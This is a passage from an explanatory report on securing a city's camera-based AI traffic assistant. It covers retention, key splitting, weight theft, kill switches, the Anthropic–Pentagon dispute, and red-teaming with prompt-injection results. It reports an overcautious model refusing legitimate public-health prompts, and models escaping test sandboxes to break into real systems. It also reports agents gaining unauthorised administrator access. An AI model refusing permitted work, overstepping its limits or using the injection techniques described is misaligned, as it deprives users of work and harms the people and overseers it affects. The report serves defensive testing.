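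Where the city does need video, it can delete it sooner. With 4,000 cameras, cutting retention from 30 days to 3 reduces what a state can seize at once from 120,000 camera-days to 12,000. A state that stays gets more. If the city keeps footage for *r* days and an occupier or a court order collects new footage for a further *d* days, the total is

4,000 × (*r* + *d*) camera-days

| Retention | Seized on one day | Seized with 30 more days of access |
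|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 7 days | 28,000 | 148,000 |
| 3 days | 12,000 | 132,000 |

Short retention removes 90% of what a sudden raid would find, but only 45% of what a state would have after a month. It mainly limits what the state can learn about the time before the seizure, which matters a great deal to somebody who attended a protest the week before a coup. But a cyclist who leaves hospital five days after a crash will also find the footage gone. The city can reduce this problem by copying the few minutes around each reported crash to a separate store.

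A government can also order an organisation to stop deleting data. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. The case was a civil dispute between companies and had no military purpose, but it showed that a company can follow its deletion policy only while the law allows it.

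### Splitting control of the keys

Encryption lets an organisation store data that it can't read. If only users hold the keys, a government that seizes the servers gets unreadable files and has to approach each user. The government may instead order the company to withdraw the encryption. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain in February 2025, after the British government reportedly demanded access. Users elsewhere kept it, and the public learned of the change.

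Users can't hold all the keys to a system that has to read their data. A cloud AI model needs the text of a question to answer it, and the passers-by in the city's footage never opened an account. The city can instead divide a key among several offices. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to do this so that any two of three holders can recover the key, but a single holder learns nothing about it.

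The method hides the key *K* in a straight line, *y* = *K* + *rx*, where *r* is a random number. Suppose *K* is 20 and *r* is 7. The traffic office gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 27, the city auditor gets 34 and a local court gets 41. The traffic office and the auditor can subtract 27 from 34 to find the slope, 7, then subtract 7 from 27 to recover the key, 20. The traffic office cannot find the key alone, because a line through its one point could cross the *y*-axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so even the size of a share reveals nothing about the key.

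The city's search program needs today's footage to handle reports, so only the two older days would be locked with a divided key. Soldiers who took over the traffic office could then read 4,000 camera-days, but would need the auditor or the court to read the other 8,000. Each day should have its own key, because opening one day for a crash investigation would otherwise open both. The scheme protects well against a single corrupt official, a local commander or a new supplier. It would not stop a national government that can give orders to all three offices, because only two of them need to sign.

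Publishing the demands the city receives is the weakest measure, because it happens after the data has gone. The city could report how many demands arrived, who sent them and how many camera-days it handed over. Secrecy orders can prevent this, and US companies may report national-security demands only in broad numerical ranges. Even a rough count would let courts, journalists and voters challenge a rise from 4 demands a year to 400.

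### RFC 7258 and surveillance as an attack

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted a version of this assumption in May 2014, the year after the Prism revelations. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, records the IETF's consensus. It defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, often secret surveillance that gathers the contents of communications or data about them, such as who contacted whom.

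"Attack" is a technical term here and implies nothing about motive. A government looking for terrorists, a company building advertising profiles and a criminal collecting passwords can all tap the same cable in the same way. A protocol can't distinguish between them, so the designer has to treat them alike. The 1972 Air Force panel chose the term "malicious user" for a similar reason.

RFC 7258, by Farrell and Tschofenig, asks protocol designers to be ready to explain whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to their work and how they took it into account, but doesn't require them to defeat it. It aims to make mass collection more expensive, so that a state has to choose its targets. It adds that making networks unmanageable would not be acceptable. That risk is real, because encryption that stops a spy also stops a school's web filter and a company's search for malware.

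Later standards followed the policy. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts parts of the opening exchange that earlier versions sent in the clear. But transport encryption protects data only while it travels. It would not have stopped Prism, which obtained data from the companies that held it. The city should encrypt video between its cameras and its storage system, and still assume that somebody will demand the stored video with a court order.

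### What a contract can enforce

AI companies also try to limit military use through contracts and usage policies. The best-documented test is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this prohibition "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

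The court's account of Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, lets readers compare the ways a supplier might restrict a customer.

| Limit | How it works | Effect inside the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | Anthropic can object if it learns of a breach, but it can't see the prompts |
| Live safeguards | A program checks requests and may block them | The program records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and can't intervene |
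| Training | The model refuses some requests | Refusals continue wherever the model runs |
| Remote control | The supplier changes the model or turns it off | Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Supply | The supplier declines to provide a new version | The customer keeps an ageing model or changes supplier |

Training is the only one of these limits that works inside a closed military network without the customer's cooperation, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control, a public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to enable appropriate use. A trained refusal depends on what the model can infer from a request, and a disease laboratory's questions may look like those of someone planning to poison people.

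In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

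Courts have split over those designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that officials had backed away from their claim that the company had a back door. She also noted that the Defense Production Act applies to companies that are essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same company a threat to it.

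On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

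That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

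The one clear effect of the contract terms was to bring the disagreement into the open before the Pentagon extended its use of Claude to a new platform. The terms gave Anthropic no way to see what the military was doing with the copies it already had, and they couldn't stop the government from excluding the company for insisting on them. Whether the government can do that depends on the courts.

### Whether suppliers should restrict an elected government

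Many people think the Pentagon was right. Defence is a basic duty of the state, and a democracy uses elections, legislatures and courts to hold its government responsible for how it fights, whereas a company's chief executive is unelected. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company".

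The practical argument is at least as strong, because soldiers have to know that their equipment will work. The appeals court took seriously what it called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. No commander could rely on that under fire. Suppliers have made such decisions before. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol because he thought Ukraine would use it to attack the Russian fleet.

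A blanket refusal to supply armed forces would also harm countries under attack. Ukraine has defended itself with commercial drones, satellite links and software, and withholding them would have helped Russia. Anthropic doesn't propose such a refusal. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. His objections were that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose human targets without supervision, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can now do.

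Supporters of Anthropic's position answer that a government's right to command its forces doesn't entitle it to every company's products on its own terms. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. Henderson was more worried about the next supplier, which would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The term "all lawful uses" also protects people only as well as the law does, and the government asking for it will often be the first to interpret the law.

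The democratic argument is convincing about who should command an operation. It is less convincing as a reason to punish a company that states its conditions before anyone relies on the product, because the government can still buy from a competitor, build its own system or ask the legislature for new powers. It is a strong argument against restrictions that a supplier hides or changes after delivery. The city could likewise state its conditions openly if the army asked to use its cameras. It might agree to help guide ambulances after an air raid, under a published agreement that names the cameras and ends after 30 days, and refuse in advance to help identify protesters.

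### Keeping model weights from being stolen

A supplier's contract doesn't bind someone who steals a model's weights. The thief can run the model without the supplier's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that a laboratory could probably stop. It grades those attackers by their resources, unlike Wei and Xiong, who grade attackers by position.

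| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

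RAND's security level SL5 assumes an attacker with a thousand times the budget of the one assumed at SL3, so a laboratory that can stop criminals may still be unable to stop a state that badly wants its model. RAND recommends keeping the weights on few machines, giving few people access to them, and limiting the bandwidth of connections to those machines so that nobody can copy the weights out unnoticed.

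Limiting a machine's outgoing traffic works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in 33 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the copy takes 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. A thief who first compresses the weights to half a byte each needs less than six days, and the limit doesn't affect one who carries out a disk.

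In May 2025 Anthropic announced a standard with more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including preliminary limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The standard aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, which puts it at roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommends protections up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would need help from national-security agencies.

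No leading laboratory appears to have shown publicly that it could keep out a state's best attackers. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. They were not trying to steal weights for anyone, but the incident suggests that this level of security is still far off. National agencies are probably the only organisations with enough experience of such attackers to help, but a laboratory that accepts their help gives one state more access in order to keep another out. Supplying the military has a similar side effect, because a copy of a model on the military's own computers is beyond the supplier's control and is one more copy to protect.

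### Remote disabling

A remote shutdown switch can disable a stolen or misused system, but an attacker or a government can also use it against honest customers.

This dispute has mainly been about computer chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025 US senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to verify their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile states and destroy trust in American technology.

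Location checks and kill switches are different things, and critics sometimes treat them as one. To check a location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

200 × *t* / 2 kilometres away

If a chip answers the server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of it. A slower answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy, and a smuggler who extracts the chip's key can answer from somewhere other than the chip's location. The check indicates where a chip is but can't turn it off.

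Disabling chips needs a further mechanism, and the choice determines who could misuse it. With a direct "off" command, anyone who steals the signing key can shut down every chip that obeys the command. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024) discusses the alternative of expiring licences. A chip might stop working after 30 days unless it receives a new licence. A thief with the signing key could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't directly stop anyone else's. However, an attacker who destroyed the licence server would stop every chip that relies on it within 30 days. Separate keys for each customer would limit the damage from a theft, and dividing each key among several organisations would make theft harder.

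Supporters of such mechanisms can fairly reply that chips already accept signed software updates, so their makers already hold a dangerous key. But an update key can do harm only if the owner installs the update, whereas a switch has to work against the owner's wishes. The history of lawful wiretaps supports Reber. US telephone companies must maintain systems that let police listen to calls with court approval. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' testimony to Congress, *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), describes how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon got into at least nine US telecommunications networks and compromised parts that support this wiretapping. The stolen data included recordings of calls between senior US officials.

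A supplier that runs an AI model on its own computers needs no special switch to cut off users, because it can stop answering their requests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes how the US Commerce Department used this power on June 12, 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic. A foreign city whose traffic assistant relied on Fable 5 would have had no say in the decision. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear.

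Anthropic couldn't turn off the Pentagon's copies of its model because they ran on computers it didn't control. It did run the computers that served customers abroad, so the government could order it to cut them off. A buyer that can't tolerate being cut off therefore needs its own copy of a model, while a supplier that wants to be able to stop misuse has to keep the model on its own machines. The city's safest course is to make sure that losing the assistant is only an inconvenience. The traffic signals should return to fixed timings, and staff should be able to read the reports themselves.

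### When civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target

Military use also affects whether an enemy may attack a system with bombs. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, protects civilian objects, but an object can lose that protection. Under Article 52 an attacker has to show two things:

- the object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use;
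- destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

If in doubt whether something normally used by civilians is making such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Even a lawful target may not be attacked when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified the protocol, though states widely accept the core of this definition as binding on everyone. The United States reads the definition more broadly than most, to include some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort.

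A data centre can count as civilian or military. Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Middle East with drones in March 2026. According to testimony by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, the strike on one centre caused no substantial disruption, but the strike on the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. Iran said it wanted to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

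The strikes are hard to defend on the basis of that statement alone. An attacker that still has to identify a building's role is in doubt about it, and the protocol then requires the attacker to presume civilian use. The strikes might be easier to defend if Iran had good evidence that the centres were processing intelligence for air strikes, but it would still have had to weigh the military advantage against the effects on civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether those effects include the loss of a banking service or only death, injury and physical damage. The public evidence doesn't establish what the two centres were doing.

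Article 58 places a duty on the defending side as well. As far as feasible, a state must keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from those objectives. Cloud computing makes this harder because providers save money by running many customers' work on the same machines. A bank may share a building with an air force without either knowing. A government could require separate sites for military computing, but these would cost more and might be easier for an enemy to find. Small countries with only one or two large data centres may have no realistic alternative to sharing.

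The city faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If the army used the traffic assistant to give convoys green lights and watch for enemy vehicles, the control room might become a lawful target, along with the computers that also help ambulances through traffic. The city can offer the army a separate set of cameras, with its own servers outside the centre, and refuse all military use of the assistant. A law-abiding enemy would then have no good reason to bomb the control room, though this wouldn't stop an enemy that ignores the law. The army could also keep working if the city had to shut the assistant down.

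## Testing against attackers who adapt

The city's design now includes a monitor, a token for each report, labels on its data and an outside auditor, but nobody has tried to defeat any of them. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out what a real attacker could do. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try and how much of the system the owner lets them see.

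### The test in five steps

The city can test its public form as follows.

1. *State the claim.* "The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. The city claims that someone who can only file reports can't obtain footage outside a report's token, learn who appears in the footage, or change a signal without an operator's approval.
2. *Fix the attacker's knowledge and budget.* The testers control only the text and photographs in reports, which is grade A1 on Wei and Xiong's scale. They may spend $10,000, the price of bribing two operators.
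3. *Let the attacker see the defence.* Following Kerckhoffs' principle, the testers get the monitor's rules and the assistant's instructions. They also see the outcome of each attempt.
4. *Attack the whole system.* The testers use the real form, so their text passes through the same filters, models, monitor and mail service as a resident's.
5. *Record harm, completed tasks and attempts.* The city counts footage released and signals changed, and how many attempts each success took. It also sends in ordinary reports, because an assistant that refused every report would pass any security test.

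Testing one component alone can miss weaknesses in the rest of the system. Claude Fable 5.1 hands requests that may involve hacking to the older Opus 4.8. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against this arrangement in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports in Fable 5.1's system card that the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, or 18 with an extra safeguard that inspects incoming text. In the test without that safeguard, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

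### Why known attacks make a system look safer

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare. However, developers can train their models to resist it, and people wrote its attacks for other systems. In January 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks that CAISI wrote for it succeeded much more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same pattern in twelve defences.

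The gap between fixed and adaptive tests remains in newer models. On the coding part of Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attackers had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios, and a version with longer training succeeded in 38. The fixed and adaptive results aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive attackers had more attempts and had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, since real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection with every attempt. Neither 0.3% nor 38 out of 40 is a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

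By autumn 2026, human attackers rarely succeeded against the best models, and some people wondered whether prompt injection was solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 16 AI agents working in eight teams. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get a model to take an unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when its task was to book a tutoring session. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

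The table shows how many scenarios the agents broke within 150 attempts, depending on which model ran them.

| Model running the attack | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 | 13 |

With all 320 attempts, the strongest attacker broke 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. It was better than the others at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task. Access to the target's reasoning also helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke eight scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon when it could read that reasoning and none when it couldn't.

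Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that surround the models in Google's products, so the success rates don't apply to the products themselves. The planted actions were also harmless, and a model might refuse harmful ones. The researchers reply that an attacker can build a harmful action from harmless-looking steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

### No successes in 300 attempts

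Suppose the city's testers file 300 reports and none of them gets past the defences. If each report succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At 1%, an attacker who filed a hundred reports would have a better-than-even chance of at least one success. When no attempts succeed, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper bound, so the city would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single success in 300 attempts would raise it to about 1.6%.

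The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that at least one of ten attempts against a small open model would succeed 99.6% of the time, but only 93.6% if the attacker kept sending the same prompt. In the extreme case, each prompt either always works or never does, so sending 30 prompts ten times each would provide only as much evidence as 30 attempts, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

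Even with varied attempts, the bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, not to better ones. The three weaker attackers in the Google DeepMind study each attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios and never succeeded. If those 300 trials were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be near 1%. The fourth attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

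The city should therefore record who made the 300 attempts, what they knew and what they spent. If the testers find a flaw, the city has to repair it and then pay for new attacks, because repeating the old ones would show only that the repair stops attacks the city already knows about.

### What a public competition adds

A competition brings in many attackers with different ideas and pays those who succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to get the model to do something harmful and not reveal it in its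 final answer to the user.

The participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Anthropic and Google have since released much more resistant models. A success rate per attempt can be misleading. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

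Attacks that worked on the most resistant model were also the most effective against the others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. None of the rerun attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulated "holodeck", worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. A city that buys a cheaper model should therefore test it with attacks developed against the most resistant ones.

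The participants could see the whole conversation before their text appeared and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most real attackers know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text. That claim is too strong, because the rates average experts with beginners, and an expert with the same information could succeed more often. The competition also didn't test attackers who plant a second text after seeing how the agent responds to the first.

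CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming competitions show what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist known attacks. These competitions have to be repeated as models and attacks change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August, and has since organised a three-week contest against complete agent products. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. The city can't afford anything similar, but it can hire a few testers and give them the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published.

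### Starting with the attacker inside

If the model ignores every hidden instruction in a test, no forbidden request reaches the monitor, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor works. The city therefore needs a second exercise that begins as if an attacker had already broken in. Testers start with control of the model, or with a single credential, and measure the blast radius, everything they can reach or damage from there. A tester or a short program takes the model's place and can send any request.

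Many agent security problems have no standard adversarial test, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The city therefore has to design its own exercise.

Before the exercise, the city writes down what each starting point should allow. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracing who passed authority to whom separately from where information can travel, because an agent can control a tool and still receive hostile text from it.

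| The testers start with | What they should be able to reach | What they try |
|---|---|---|
| The model, during the Mill Road report | Six hours of blurred video and a choice of two prepared replies | Requesting a fourth camera, writing to an outside address, changing a signal |
| A copy of that report's token | The same video, for ten minutes | Using the token after eleven minutes |
| One operator's login | Plate searches near a recorded crash | Searching with an invented crash, or across the city without a second approval |
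| The camera supplier's account | Nothing, except during an agreed repair | Logging in at night, or moving from a camera to the footage store |

Suppose the search program refuses the request for a fourth camera, but the testers find that its shared cache of recent clips doesn't check tokens. By mid-afternoon the cache holds clips from 80 reports, each covering a quarter of a camera-day:

80 × 0.25 = 20 camera-days

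That is 80 times what the token should allow. Testers working through the public form would have found the flaw only if they had first hijacked the model. The city can make the cache check tokens and then rerun the same program, which takes almost no effort because the program doesn't have to hijack a model.

The exercise doesn't measure how hard it is to get in, so it can't replace the test of the public form. It also gives the testers access that the city tries to deny everyone else, so they should work with staged footage in which city employees play the passers-by.

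### Keeping the test from hurting outsiders

An AI model looking for weaknesses in a test system may find a way out of it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing a standard hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew the models could reach the internet. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website.

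Several other precautions could have helped. Nobody had properly checked the connection before the tests began, none of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

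Finding the incidents also took a long time. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed some runs that had internet access. A wider search of 481 million records found no other cases as serious. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. It still believed that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents.

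The practices that Anthropic now asks its outside testers to follow would also suit the city:

- Check the seal before every test. The sandbox should allow a connection only to the model, and the key for that connection should stay outside it.
- Have the model look for a way out first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it finds one.
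- Make sure the task has a solution. An agent that can't reach its target may look for another one.
- Write limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if somebody has left the connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.
- Monitor each run live, using a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise, and end the run if the model crosses them.

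The city can build a sealed copy of its system, with a signal controller that isn't connected to any junction and a mail service that delivers only to the testers. The copy is safer to attack but may lack a flaw in the real system, such as the shared cache. So the city can also run a few attacks with harmless goals on the real system, as Kurakin and colleagues did. Testers might hide an instruction to search a camera in an empty depot, which would reveal the weakness without exposing anyone.

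### How to judge a supplier's claim

If a supplier tells the city that no attack succeeded against its product, the city should ask who tested it, what access they had, how many attempts they made and how much the defence reduced the product's usefulness. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 110 scenarios when Fable 5.1 browsed the web with its strongest safeguards, a result that shows how much the answers matter.

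| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who tested it? | Anthropic, using attacks by professional red-teamers |
| With what access? | The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1's safeguards |
| After how many attempts? | Ten in each scenario |
| At what cost to usefulness? | The result includes no count of ordinary tasks that the safeguards blocked |

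The result is encouraging, because the same attacks succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios when Anthropic turned the safeguards off. But even for attacks of this kind, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.7% of scenarios, and the test can't show what would happen if an attacker adapted to the safeguards. Anthropic published the zero result alongside the adaptive attacker's 38 successes in 40 coding scenarios. A buyer learns more from a supplier that publishes both results than from one that reports only zeros, and shouldn't penalise the more open supplier for the worse number.

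Outside testers are usually more credible than the supplier, although they may still depend on it. AI companies sponsored Gray Swan's competition and helped write the paper about it, but participants earned prizes by breaking those companies' models. Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan had to correct its results after finding that some Claude models had used extended reasoning in tests labelled as running without it. The city should ask for the exact test settings and check that they match the ones it will use.

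A benchmark built from an attack competition can also make comparisons between suppliers unfair. Models that people attacked in the competition tend to do worse on the benchmark, because some of the attacks were written for them. A supplier that let the public attack its model could therefore look less secure than one that refused. Anthropic now leaves the attacked models out of its comparisons.

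No supplier's test includes the city's own monitor, tokens and cache. The contract should therefore allow the city to test its own installation by attacking it, and require the supplier to announce any model change early enough for the city to repeat the test.

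## Detecting a compromise, stopping it and recovering

The city's testers knew when their attack on the shared cache began and what they took. After a real attack, the city would have to work out both from its records while stopping the assistant and keeping traffic moving.

### What to record

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need to know who asked for each action, which agent carried it out, with what authority and on what data. An entry for the Mill Road report might look like this.

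| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Public report 48,211, received at 9.40 |
| Which agent acted? | The copy of the assistant that handles reports, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| With what authority? | A token for three cameras, from 7.30 to 9.30, expiring at 9.51 |
| On what data? | Cameras 112, 113 and 114, for the full two hours |
| With what result? | The monitor refused a request for camera 115, and the mail service sent the "lane blocked" reply at 9.44 |

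The city should also keep the exact text the model read, because any hidden instruction would be in it. The log should identify footage by camera number and time instead of copying it, because a copy would remain after the city deleted the original.

The city has to keep the log much longer than the footage. Anthropic took from January to August to discover one of the break-ins its models had committed during tests. A city that took that long would have no logs to examine if it kept them for only seven days. But a year of search records shows whom the police were looking for, so the city has to protect the log as carefully as the footage.

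### Why a hijacked agent's log can look normal

When an attacker's hidden text hijacks an AI assistant, the log can accurately record a permitted search of camera 113 without recording that the hidden text prompted it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools usually look for unusual behaviour, so they may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity.

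Investigators therefore need records that the assistant didn't produce. They can compare its account of a task with the original report, the search program's list of clips and the mail service's copy of the reply. If the assistant recorded three clips and the search program released four, something is wrong.

The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. In the city, the monitor, the search program and the mail service can send their entries straight to the server that holds the auditor's independent log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a fingerprint, a short number computed from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

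fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Anyone who alters entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An attacker who controlled the server could recompute all of these, so the auditor should send the latest fingerprint to another office every hour. These copies reveal changes to entries recorded before the last copy was sent, but don't stop an attacker from cutting off new entries. The server should therefore raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

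### How many alarms are real

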